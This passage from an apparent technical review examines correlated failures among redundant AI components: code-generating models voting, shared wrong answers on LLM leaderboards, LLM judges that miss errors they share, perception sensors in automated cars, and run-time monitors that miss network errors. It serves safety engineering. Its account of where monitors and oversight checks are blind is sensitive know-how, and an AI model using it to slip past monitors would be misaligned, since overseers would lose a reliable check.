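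To compare two programs, Nogueira and colleagues counted the tests that both failed, subtracted the number expected by chance, and divided the difference by its standard deviation under independence. A score of 0 means independence, and a positive score means that the programs fail together more often than expected by chance. Suppose each program fails three tests out of ten. If the failures are independent, the programs have 0.9 failed tests in common on average. They score 3.0 if they fail the same three tests and about 1.6 if they have two failed tests in common.

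The mean score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest input that a problem allows. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures coincide more on difficult inputs. The scores exaggerate this difference, however, because the maximum score rises with the number of tests, and each problem had ten ordinary tests but an average of 20.6 edge cases. Two programs that fail identically score 3.0 on ten tests but about 4.4 on twenty.

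Their other measure, redundancy effectiveness, says how much of the benefit of independence a majority vote delivers:

redundancy effectiveness = actual gain from voting ÷ gain expected if failures were independent.

A single program or a voting group of programs counts as reliable on a problem only if it passes every test. Single programs averaged a reliability of 0.88, and groups of five reached 0.91. The effectiveness for groups of five was 0.44, which implies that reliability would have reached about 0.95 if the programs had failed independently.

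The table shows the effectiveness when the programs in a group had the same model, programming language or prompt, and when they had at least two different ones.

| What varied | Three programs: same | Three programs: different | Five programs: same | Five programs: different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

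Using different models helped most, and changing the prompt made very little difference. Adding two more programs barely changed the effectiveness, and the choice of models mattered more. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair whose failures were least correlated, reached an effectiveness of 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five.

But high effectiveness doesn't guarantee a reliable system, because it measures improvement over the members of the group. No pair of models beat the best single model. Groups of programs from GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS had a reliability of 0.97, whereas GPT-OSS alone had 0.98. A team that can identify its best component may do better using it alone than combining it with weaker ones that can outvote it.

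These results apply to majority votes. In the emergency braking system, either channel can apply the brakes, so a weak channel can't outvote a strong one.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged in it. The different patterns may give a vote among the programs some protection on the existing tests, but a new kind of input could expose the shared fault in all the programs that have it.

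Both measures assume that all tests are equally hard, which is their main weakness. Some tests within a problem are harder than others, so even programs with no common origin would fail together more often than this assumption implies. This hardly matters to a safety engineer, because a joint failure on a hard input is as dangerous as any other, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether similarity between the models caused the joint failures.

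### When two models give the same wrong answer

It is easier to check whether two models make the same mistake on multiple-choice questions than in programs, because a question has only a few wrong answers and a program can fail in many ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used published answers from two leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on a common set of questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had 71 models and 14,042 questions.

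When two models both got a Hugging Face question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, averaged across pairs of models. Picking among the wrong answers at random would have given 12.7%. On Helm the average was 60%, compared with one third by chance. The chance rates differ because most Hugging Face questions offered ten answers and the Helm questions offered four.

The agreement rate measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Suppose each model gets 20% of questions wrong. Both are wrong on 4% of questions if their errors are independent, and on 20% if they always err together. With an agreement rate of 0.60, they would give the same wrong answer on 2.4% of questions in the first case and 12% in the second.

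Agreement on wrong answers above the level expected from random choice also doesn't show by itself that two models have a common origin. Question writers try to make some wrong answers tempting, and models with nothing in common may choose the same one.

Some pairs of models agreed far more than tempting wrong answers could plausibly explain. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and the company Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of questions, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two. A safety engineer who bought both models would get almost no diversity, even though they come from different companies.

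Kim and colleagues treat their study partly as a large test of the *component-sharing hypothesis*, the idea from earlier research that models built from the same components are more likely to produce correlated outputs. They used regression to estimate how agreement varies with each characteristic of a pair of models when the others are held fixed. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer was associated with an increase of 0.066 in the agreement rate, and sharing an architecture with an increase of 0.076. On Helm, sharing a developer was associated with a smaller increase of 0.022.

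### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

More accurate models also had higher agreement rates, even when they came from different developers. The regression for Helm gives an agreement rate of about 0.60 for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 0.74 for two that are each one standard deviation more accurate. If this holds generally, a system that uses the two most accurate models on the market may have fewer errors, but a larger proportion of those errors may be identical.

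*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different metric, CAPA. According to Kim and colleagues, CAPA adjusts for the models' accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probability that each model assigns to every answer. The probabilities can show a similarity that a simple count of matching answers would miss, because two models might choose different wrong answers while each assigns almost as much probability to the other's choice as to its own.

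Nogueira and colleagues found that their stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, which seems to contradict this. They suggest that strong models avoid the simple errors that weak models have in common. Both results can be true, because Nogueira and colleagues measured whether two programs fail the same tests, while the other studies compared the answers that models choose. A strong model might seldom fail alongside another but give the same wrong answer when it does. Contest programs also allow many more kinds of mistake than multiple-choice questions do.

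Some of the convergence has a less worrying explanation. As models improve, the questions they still get wrong are increasingly those with a misleading choice or a mistake in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to make the same error. The braking system has a similar problem when annotators miss a half-hidden child in both the training set and the test set. Rechecking the answers to questions that many accurate models "miss" in the same way would show how much of the convergence comes from mistakes in the key.

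Identical mistakes are a problem when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues studied the common practice of using a language model as a judge, which marks other models' answers by comparing them with its own. The judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it has made the same mistake. The judges tended to overestimate the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underestimated the accuracy of better models, because a judge marks a right answer as wrong when its own answer is wrong.

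### Algorithmic monoculture

The same concern arises when the models serve different organisations. In an *algorithmic monoculture*, many decision-makers use the same model, so a person wrongly rejected by one is likely to be rejected by the others too.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with 20 language models that rated real CVs against real job descriptions. In one version, up to 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if each firm had ranked the applicants at random.

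Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and twenty excellent recruiters would also tend to reject the same unsuitable people. The researchers therefore rated 450 pairs of CVs and jobs themselves, and found that the models' deviations from these human ratings were also correlated. They acknowledge that such ratings are subjective.

Monoculture is not always bad for applicants. Kim and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work in which about as many people find jobs under monoculture as without it, and those who receive offers have more to choose from. Redundant safety channels have no similar benefit, because when all the braking system's networks miss a person, their agreement about the next person doesn't help the one they missed.

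### Forecasts that are wrong in the same direction

When a model gives a probability instead of choosing an answer, its error has a size and a direction. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The error was the model's probability minus the outcome, which counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A forecast of 0.7 for something that didn't happen has an error of +0.7.

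The correlation between two models' errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise" and contrasts these figures with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

The models may have learned some of the outcomes in training, because Spiro questioned them in 2025 about events that had been settled as early as 2019. Spiro flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models were correct and extremely confident. Removing the 154 flagged questions raised the average correlation from 0.77 to 0.78. This check can't detect a question whose outcome only one or two of the models had learned.

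The study's definition of error is a bigger problem. Each model's error is its forecast minus the outcome, and subtracting the same outcome from both forecasts is enough to produce a high correlation. Suppose half the questions resolve as yes, and two models give forecasts that are unrelated to the outcome and to each other. If each model's forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.25, the two models' errors still have a correlation of 0.8. The study's figures are therefore weak evidence that the models resemble each other. The comparison with human forecasters is fair only if the human figures come from errors calculated the same way on similar questions.

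Calculating the correlation separately for questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no would remove the effect, because every question in a group has the same outcome. A high correlation within both groups would show that the models tend to be too confident about the same events.

### Experiments that control what models share

Companies choose which models to submit to leaderboards, so researchers who want to control what the models have in common have to train some themselves. Li and colleagues did this in a study for Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler that examined three scenarios.

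In one experiment, models with different designs learned from the same data. When they predicted Californian house prices, every pair of models had positively correlated errors, and the correlations were strongest between models of similar design. Random forests, XGBoost and generalised additive models formed one strongly correlated group, and two small neural networks formed another. The pattern was less uniform when models recognised objects in photographs. Convolutional networks, which are designed for images, were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly with the other models. Correlations were more widespread among eight large language models fine-tuned on financial news, which the researchers attribute to the models' similar architectures.

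Another scenario kept the method and data the same but gave each model slightly different information. The researchers trained eight models to predict house prices, withholding a different fact about the districts, such as population, from each. The models' errors remained strongly correlated when the missing fact was unimportant, but were less correlated when it predicted prices well, as location and income did. An engineer who gives two components different inputs should therefore check that the differing inputs affect the answer.

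The third scenario compared only the average error rates of models fine-tuned from the same base model, not their errors on the same inputs. Models built on the image networks VGG16 and VGG19 made fewer errors than those built on ResNet50 and ResNet101, whichever set of images they were trained on.

The training sets were also small, with 2,000 images for the picture tasks and 300 examples per category for the text tasks, and the researchers didn't try to maximize the models' accuracy. Carefully trained models would make fewer errors, and the remaining errors could be either more or less correlated. More importantly, the shared-data scenario has no comparison group. Every model in it learned from the same data, so the experiment shows how much a different design helps but not how much different data would.

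*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) comes closer to a test of shared data. It examines how much a company gains by privately testing many variants of a model and publishing only the best score, which depends on how alike the variants are. Yang and Chen fine-tuned families of models under controlled conditions and found that the correlation between variants' results was about 0.01 higher when the variants were trained on the same mixture of data. They didn't assign the training settings at random, so something else could explain such a small difference.

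Their work also shows that the correlation depends heavily on the type of question. They tested five variants of one small base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on general-knowledge questions and mathematical word problems, and measured the correlation in whether the variants answered correctly. It was 0.94 for the general-knowledge questions, 0.40 for the word problems, and 0.90 for all the questions pooled. The pooled figure was close to the general-knowledge figure because there were more than ten times as many general-knowledge questions as word problems.

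Leaderboards usually give each test equal weight, however many questions it contains. The correlation between the variants' leaderboard scores was 0.46, about half the pooled figure, because scores based on fewer questions vary more from sample to sample, so the word problems dominated the result. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects instead of single questions, the correlation was 0.92. The correlation between the variants therefore depends on how the tests are weighted and what is resampled. Someone evaluating the camera network and the monitor would also have to choose how to weight scenes, because a figure pooled over all recorded scenes would mostly describe ordinary daytime driving, even if the requirement depended on children at dusk.

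### Whether sharing a component causes the joint failures

Few of these experiments can show a designer whether replacing a shared component would make joint failures rarer, because a high correlation between failures has several possible causes. The inputs may be hard for any system, the models may have learned from the same text, or one model may be a copy of the other.

The best way to separate these causes is to compare pairs that share a component with pairs that don't, on the same inputs. Nogueira and colleagues did this for models and found that voting among three programs delivered 27% of the possible gain when the programs came from one model and 44% when they came from different models. Since the problems were the same in both cases, this supports the hypothesis that sharing a component makes programs fail together. But even with different models, voting missed more than half of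 the possible gain. Hard tests may account for the rest, or the models may have learned the same patterns from the same public code.

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern. On Hugging Face, an average pair of models with different developers and different architectures gave the same wrong answer to about 40% of the questions both got wrong, three times the rate expected by chance. Sharing both a developer and an architecture added about 14 percentage points. These are associations among existing models, and models with the same architecture often also have the same base model or similar training data, so the regression doesn't show which of these to change. It also explains only about a third of the variation between the Hugging Face pairs.

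If text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 have an undisclosed common origin, comparisons of this kind still count them as a pair from different companies. Such pairs raise the agreement rate of the supposedly unrelated models, which makes sharing look less important than it is.

Spiro offers some evidence that a common source of text matters. Before ChatGPT was released, human forecasters overestimated the probability of events in much the same subjects as the models later did. The correlation between the two patterns was 0.87, and Spiro suggests that the models inherited human biases from their training text. However, the correlation is based on only five subjects and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It may also arise partly because technology questions are hard for both people and models.

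In contrast, hard samples seemed to explain the dependence in Li's experiment on network traffic. The effect of a shared model may vary by task, as the correlations of 0.94 and 0.40 within one family of models suggest.

A more decisive experiment would compare four groups of networks: those that share a base model and training data, those that share only the base model, those that share only the data, and those that share neither. Researchers would train many networks in each group from different random starting points, bring them to similar accuracy and test them all on the same inputs. They could then compare the groups to estimate how many joint failures a separate data set or base model prevents. The joint failures in the group that shares neither would show how many remain because some inputs are hard or because every data set has the same gaps.

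None of the studies described here did all of this. A laboratory can afford to do it with small image networks, which it can train by the hundred. It costs far more with large base models, because each additional model requires another full training run. The companies that could pay for several seldom disclose their existing models' training data.

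## Redundant perception and run-time monitors in vehicles

Automated cars usually get their redundancy from different sensors instead of several versions of one program. Their designers assume that cameras, lidar and radar miss things on different occasions, and that a run-time monitor raises an alarm when a perception network is wrong. Both assumptions of independence are partly true, but sensors and monitors can depend on the same weather, labels and gaps in the data.

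### How independence reduces the testing effort

Splitting a safety target between independent channels greatly reduces the testing needed. If a car must miss no more than one pedestrian in a million encounters, testing the whole car takes about three million encounters without a miss. If either a camera channel or a lidar channel can apply the brakes, and their misses are independent, they can each miss up to one pedestrian in 1,000. Both channels can be tested against that limit in the same 3,000 or so encounters, with no misses by either.

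But suppose that when the camera misses a pedestrian, the lidar misses the same one 10% of the time. The camera can then miss no more than one pedestrian in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 encounters to show. Engineers also have to justify the 10% figure, and they can do so only with data on pedestrians that the camera missed. To be 95% confident that the figure is no higher than 10%, they need about 30 camera misses in which the lidar detected the pedestrian every time. A camera that misses one pedestrian in 100,000 takes about three million encounters to produce 30 misses, which eliminates the whole reduction in testing.

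*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives a similar example from the development of BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams. Three channels, based on a camera, a lidar and a radar, vote on whether there is a pedestrian, and the car brakes if at least two detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the channels miss zero, one and two pedestrians. The framework estimates each miss rate as (misses + 1)/(encounters + 2), so that a channel with no observed misses doesn't count as perfect. If the channels are independent, the probability that at least two of them miss the same pedestrian is about

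(1 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 3)/1,002² ≈ 1.1 in 100,000.

Testing the complete voting system to reach the same estimate would take about 100,000 failure-free encounters, 100 times as many. The framework presents independence as an assumption for a first analysis. If one encounter in 10,000 involves a condition that makes two channels miss, the true failure rate is about ten times the estimate. This condition also has a 90% chance of never occurring in the 1,000 test encounters.

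BMW's designers chose two-out-of-three voting because the car must also avoid braking for no reason. With this scheme, one faulty channel can neither trigger the brakes nor block them. Betschinske and colleagues explain that ISO's example for emergency braking requires unwanted braking to be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause.

Splitting a performance target in this way doesn't lower a channel's ASIL. Part 9 permits a lower level only if each channel can meet the original requirement by itself, and every perception channel sometimes misses things even when nothing has broken. According to the framework, each channel must therefore keep its original level despite the redundancy, which the framework describes as a flaw in the standard.

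### Physical causes that affect several sensors

The argument for independent sensors is based on physics. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca et al., 2026) reviews how cameras, lidar and radar go wrong. The table uses its findings to compare the sensors under four conditions.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | Glare hides detail. | Little effect | Little effect |
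| Fog | Contrast falls. | Range falls, and fewer measurements come back. | Little effect |
| Dirt, water or ice on the sensor | Drops or condensation obscure the image. | Deposits block the laser light. | Deposits weaken the signal. |
| Heat | Focusing mechanisms can fail. | Calibration can drift. | Calibration can drift. |

A camera and a lidar provide good redundancy in low sun but poor redundancy in fog. Adding a radar helps in fog, but slush covering the front of the car can impair all three. All three can also miss an object while working correctly, as when a parked van hides a child from them.

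Calibration and timing errors are harder to notice because each sensor may be working correctly. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and its camera images reach the computer a tenth of a second later than its lidar measurements. Unless the software corrects for the delay, the same pedestrian appears in two places 2 metres apart. A rule that requires both sensors to report an object in the same place could reject two correct detections.

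Sensor fusion, the software that combines the sensors' outputs, is also a single component on which the whole car depends. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe how it failed in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then repeatedly changed its classification of her between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown", and never correctly predicted her path. More sensors would not necessarily have helped, because the existing ones had already detected her. Bloomfield and Rushby call the car's fusion method particularly poor, but add that nobody knows how to assure the better methods now in use.

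Fusion can also conceal a loss of redundancy. Possenti and colleagues point out that it can compensate for a degraded sensor without identifying which one is faulty. A car could therefore drive normally with a failing lidar until it reached a scene the camera couldn't handle. Designers need a separate diagnostic function to detect the lidar failure.

Possenti and colleagues use the term *synergistic faults* for conditions that arise when several different faults interact. These faults can fall under different standards. For example, ISO 21448 covers a dirty lidar window, while ISO 26262 covers a software error in a camera. Earlier studies paid little attention to such combinations, so they published 94 routines that add faults to recorded camera, lidar and radar data at four levels of severity. Engineers could use these routines to degrade two sensors at once and count how often both miss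 the same object. The paper's examples show what the faults look like but don't measure how often sensor fusion fails.

Engineers can also overlook a common cause by studying one sensor at a time. BMW's framework recommends that a factor affecting several channels stay in the analysis even if its effect on each is weak. It also warns against treating perception and braking separately. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop, so a model that treats the two as unrelated can underestimate the risk.

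### What different sensors can learn in common

A camera network and a lidar network can share mistakes that come from their training labels rather than from sensor physics. In BMW's example, engineers train the three channels on independently collected data sets to make joint failures less likely. However, Bloomfield and Rushby note that training sets are so large that another AI system often labels them. If the same system labels all three sets, its mistakes can reach all three channels.

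Some situations are also missing from everyone's data. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels, as happened in a Cruise robotaxi accident. Others occur in the data but remain hard for several sensors. BMW's framework gives the example of a stationary vehicle, which may be harder to detect than a moving one for more than one type of sensor. The framework therefore estimates each channel's performance separately for each kind of scenario, which removes the part of the dependence that comes from mixing easy and hard scenarios.

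Many designs train one fusion network on camera and lidar data together. Training reduces the error of the combined output. If the camera part already finds most people in daylight, the lidar part has little influence on that error, and training may never make the lidar part good at finding people by itself. A designer who counts two sensors as two channels should test the network with each input switched off in turn, because good results with both sensors working don't show that either is an adequate backup.

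Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, tested whether different views of the same object make networks' errors independent. They gave networks up to five flat projections of each three-dimensional handwritten digit, as a simple substitute for different sensors. Using different projections reduced the correlation between errors, but not enough to reduce testing as much as independent channels would allow. The digits are much simpler than street scenes, and projections of one shape differ less than a photograph and a radar signal do. The experiment is therefore more useful as evidence that different inputs don't guarantee independent errors than as an estimate of how dependent real sensors' errors are.

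### Joint misses on recorded drives

*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares camera and lidar detections of 187,544 labelled objects from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. The camera detected but the lidar missed 16.8% of traffic cones, 14.2% of bicycles and 13.7% of pedestrians, but only 5.3% of cars and 2.9% of trucks. The camera helped most with small objects and at distances of 10 to 30 m, where lidar measurements were already sparse but the image still had enough detail.

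This is good evidence that the sensors have different weaknesses, but it doesn't show that they fail independently. Testing independence also requires the number of objects that both sensors missed. Suppose the lidar missed 200 of 1,000 pedestrians and the camera detected 137 of those, matching the 13.7% in the study, so both sensors missed the other 63. If the camera missed 150 pedestrians in all, independent failures would produce only about 30 joint misses. Joint misses would be about twice as common as expected under independence, even though the camera detected most of the pedestrians the lidar missed.

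Distance makes detection harder for both sensors. The study's measure of joint coverage falls from about 0.95 within 10 m to about 0.42 beyond 50 m. This matters most at high speeds, since a car travelling at 100 km/h needs more than 50 m to stop.

Any such count also leaves out people whom the annotators didn't label, and these may include the people most likely to escape both sensors.

### What different kinds of monitor can detect

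A run-time monitor must detect a network's errors without access to the correct output. Three common approaches are out-of-distribution detectors, ensembles and plausibility checks.

An out-of-distribution detector checks whether the current input resembles the training data. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of one in a simulated convoy of vehicles where a neural network reads traffic signs. For red, green and blue separately, the detector measures how far an image's statistics are from those of the network's training images. It then estimates the probability that a training image would be at least that far away. If this probability is 1% or less for any colour, the vehicle treats the sign as unreliable and switches to a simpler form of cruise control.

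The detector can catch a damaged or very unusual image, but the network can still mishandle an image that resembles its training data. The emergency braking system's recorded drives contain thousands of unlabelled half-hidden people, so a half-hidden child is an ordinary input and the detector would raise no alarm. It might also accept a wheelchair user at night, even though the training data had no such example, because the overall colours of the scene would be normal.

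An ensemble is a group of networks that do the same task. If their outputs differ, the car treats the result as uncertain. This works when the networks make different mistakes, but not when they have all learned the same one. In the earlier example, networks trained on a data set with too few wheelchair users missed them 90% of the time. Three networks trained on that set would all miss the same wheelchair user about 73% of the time, and because their outputs agreed, the car would not treat the result as uncertain.

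A plausibility check compares a neural network's outputs with rules that engineers wrote by hand. One such rule is that a pedestrian just in front of the car can't vanish from one moment to the next. These rules don't inherit mistakes from the training data, but this one works only for pedestrians the network has already detected. If the network never detects a half-hidden child, its output doesn't break the rule.

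### How often monitors miss a network's errors

A monitor's value as a backup depends on the probability that it raises no alarm when the network is wrong and on how many false alarms it raises. Its overall accuracy is a poor measure of that value.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) evaluates run-time monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network made errors on about 20% of the images. Together, the monitors rejected about half of those images, so roughly 10% of all images still led to an undetected error. The monitors also made the system unavailable about 30% of the time it could have worked. Discarding images at random, with a similar loss of availability, would catch about a third of the errors, so the monitors were only somewhat better than chance.

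The landing study also offers evidence of dependence between monitor and network. Monitors that rely on the network's internal workings were less effective on corrupted images, because corruption that disturbed the network also disturbed them. A separate out-of-distribution detector caught those images more reliably. The paper therefore recommends removing clearly abnormal images first and using the network-based monitor only on the rest.

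*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports a better result for a monitor that tracks objects over time. In 100 difficult driving scenarios, the perception network failed 31 times without signaling a problem, and the monitor detected 29 of these failures. In the two it missed, the network confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. With only 31 failures, the monitor's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 21%.

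The paper describes this as a gap in the specification, not a failure of the monitor. The pedestrian is in the same danger either way, because both the network and its backup failed. The paper proposes a new rule that the network must not report a statue when a pedestrian is actually present. Engineers can check this rule against labelled recordings, but a car on the road would need another source of information about whether a pedestrian is present, and the monitor's independence would then depend on that source.

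*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) provides a comparison from outside driving. It studied programs written by AI agents, and many of these programs included checks on their own operation. The built-in checks missed 59% of the 111 failures that the paper classes as blind. A separate monitor that an agent wrote on request missed 30%, or 24% if the agent had seen examples of the program failing. A general monitor missed only 3%. The results fit the idea that whoever overlooks a problem in a program is likely to overlook it in the program's checks too, though the general monitor may have been better for other reasons.

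When the researchers told the agents to record every kind of object and the range of every number, the monitors missed no failures but raised alarms in 99.8% of ordinary episodes, too many to be useful. Requiring the agents to calibrate the monitors hardly helped. The monitors raised no alarms in the agents' final tests, but the agents ran those tests on a handful of their own recordings, and the monitors then failed on new ones. A car maker that tunes a monitor on the network's training drives could make the same mistake.

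### A simple channel that might be perfect

If two complex channels can't be shown to fail independently, designers can pair a complex channel with a very simple one. In 2012, Littlewood and Rushby argued for a way to calculate how much reliability can be claimed for such a pair. They replace the simple channel's failure rate with the probability that the channel is imperfect, meaning that it will fail on at least one demand.

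Let A be a complex perception channel and B a simple backup. The system fails only if both fail, and B can fail only if it isn't perfect. Therefore

P(A and B both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is not perfect).

Suppose A fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 99% probability that B is perfect. The probability that both fail on a given demand is then at most 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000. This bound is conservative because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

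Multiplying A's failure rate by the probability that B is imperfect is easier to justify than multiplying two failure rates. A hard demand, such as a dark, rainy evening, can make both channels fail, but it can't change whether B is perfect, because that is fixed by B's design. Engineers can also support a claim of perfection by proving mathematically that a short program meets its specification, whereas they would need a vast number of trials to support a claim of a very low failure rate.

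The argument doesn't remove every dependence, because engineers don't know either probability exactly and may be wrong about both for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they have misunderstood the requirement. If they have, A fails on one demand in 100 and B is certainly imperfect. If they haven't, the earlier figures apply. Averaging each probability across the two cases and then multiplying the averages gives a limit of about 2 in 10,000. The correct limit, found by multiplying within each case before averaging, is about 10 in 10,000. Reviewing one requirement carefully is still far easier than observing millions of encounters.

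Bloomfield and Rushby agree that such guards support very strong claims. Their example is an AI-controlled drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain area. A conventional navigation system can check the drone's position and a conventional guidance system can turn it back, and neither system needs to interpret images.

### Why a simple checker still has to detect the child

Cars are harder to monitor because whether an action is safe depends on who else is on the road. A short program can calculate the safe distance to every object on a list, and engineers may be able to prove that the program is correct. But if the list comes from the main perception network, and the network has missed a child, the program will report that the road is clear even though its calculations are correct.

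*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) shows that a brief missed detection can stop a safety controller from preventing a crash. In motorway scenarios, the vehicle ahead disappeared from the perception output for more than 0.4 seconds. Emergency braking then began 0.6 seconds late on average, and the car crashed in 27.3% of runs. The controller treated the vehicle as a new object when it reappeared, so the missed detection continued to have an effect after detection resumed.

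Giving the checker its own simple perception avoids this problem. The program that brakes for any large enough cluster of lidar measurements doesn't need the network's list. Its designers might prove that it always brakes when enough measurements lie in the car's path, but the safety requirement is to brake for a child. Clothing that absorbs laser light could leave too few measurements, and a perfectly correct program would still drive on. The limit on joint failures therefore needs another term:

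P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B's program is not perfect) + P(A fails and B's sensor gives too little information).

The second term is an ordinary joint failure probability. Fog or distance could raise the chance of both events in it, so engineers still face the problem they hoped to avoid. They can reduce the term by choosing a sensor with different physical weaknesses, but not by proving the program correct.

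A simple guard also covers only some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that automatic emergency braking addresses mainly forward collisions, whereas one official study sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories. Tests by the American Automobile Association found current braking systems somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all against side collisions at junctions. More guards would cover more hazards, but they would also increase false alarms and abrupt manoeuvres. However, a car has few possible responses in the last second, mostly braking or swerving, no matter how the danger arose. A small set of guards might therefore be enough if engineers could show that the car always selects the right one.

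### Diversity and defence in depth

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that no feasible test can show that two perception systems fail independently, but they argue that diversity is still useful if the safety claim doesn't depend on it alone. Their model is a nuclear power station, where one system runs the plant, a second keeps it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down if the first two fail to keep it there.

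A car could similarly have a main AI system that drives, a second AI system with different perception software that watches for danger, and a conventionally engineered emergency brake that acts last. Suppose the main system classifies a distant object as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. Without the second system, the emergency brake would stop the car abruptly at close range. The second system would treat the object simply as an obstacle and have time to change lanes.

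The middle layer is meant to keep abrupt interventions rare, which requires only modest independence. Suppose the main system creates a dangerous situation once in 1,000 hours and the second system resolves 90% of these situations. The emergency brake then has to act once in 10,000 hours. Engineers can check a figure like 90% with a few hundred failures of the main system, many of which they could collect on test tracks or in simulation. Bloomfield and Rushby note that modest confidence in independence is feasible, even though the very high confidence needed to multiply tiny failure rates isn't.

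The second system should detect its surroundings separately, because otherwise it would miss the same child as the first. Its perception can be simpler, since it doesn't need to distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian if it keeps a generous distance from both. This would make it less vulnerable to the changing classifications in the Uber accident. But the two systems' perceptions will sometimes conflict and cause false alarms, and combining them adds another fusion component that can fail.

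Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest several emergency guards, each designed for particular conditions, such as dense traffic or open motorway. Each guard could then be simpler and cause fewer false alarms. However, the component that recognises the conditions would become a common cause of failure for all the guards, because a wrong decision would put the wrong guard in charge. They expect recognising the conditions to be easy enough to assure, perhaps without AI.

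Defence in depth means the emergency brake is needed less often, but it doesn't make the brake better. If fog hides a child from both AI systems and the brake's sensor, three layers give no more protection than one. The strongest safety claim for the car still depends on how often the brake detects what both AI systems missed.

### When driving decisions depend on perception

Perception and driving decisions can also fail together, because late detection leaves the car less time to respond. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) presents a probabilistic model of this dependence. In the model, perception detects a hazard, such as a braking car, either immediately or late. The driving policy, which chooses how to respond and includes any safety monitors, can fail in both cases but is more likely to fail after late detection.

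Popov and colleagues used recordings of human driving to estimate how often cars brake, but they had no suitable data for several failure rates, so they tried a range of values. In one experiment, the policy failed once in 100,000 hours of hazardous driving after timely detection and once in 1,000 hours after late detection. This 100-fold difference barely changed the probability of an accident, because perception was late for only one hazard in 10,000, and these cases added about 1% to the policy's failures. They treat the result as an example of the value of defence in depth, and conclude that the policy's failure rate after timely detection matters most.

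The researchers acknowledge that this conclusion depends heavily on the chosen values. They say even a perception failure rate of one in 1,000 hazards is probably very optimistic. The experiment also assumes that the car eventually detects every hazard and never crashes first.

The assumption about how often overlooked hazards lead to crashes matters most. At the model's rate, a policy fails in about 0.014 of every million five-second hazards it detects in time. If 1% of overlooked hazards led to a crash, overlooking one hazard in 10,000 would cause one crash per million hazards, about 70 times as many. The 27.3% crash rate in the motorway experiment came from deliberately dangerous scenarios, so it would be too high for ordinary driving, but it makes 1% plausible. At 1%, perception failures would cause almost all the accidents in the model, and improving the driving policy would barely reduce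 the total.

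## Attacks and hidden flaws that spread through shared models and data

Engineers can estimate how often accidental joint failures happen, because the inputs that cause them turn up by chance. For example, they can estimate how often a child steps out between parked cars and how often both of a car's networks then miss her. An attacker instead looks for an input that makes both networks fail and puts it in front of the car.

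Suppose two networks both miss the person in only one of every billion street scenes. On ordinary roads this would be an excellent result. But if an attacker can find one of those scenes and recreate it, both networks fail every time. The risk from attacks is

P(harm) = P(someone attempts the attack) × P(all channels fail, given the attack).

Neither factor can be estimated from ordinary test drives, because they contain no attacks. A low correlation between two networks' errors on recorded drives shows that inputs that defeat both are rare in ordinary driving, but an attacker may still find them easily.

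### Inputs that fool more than one network

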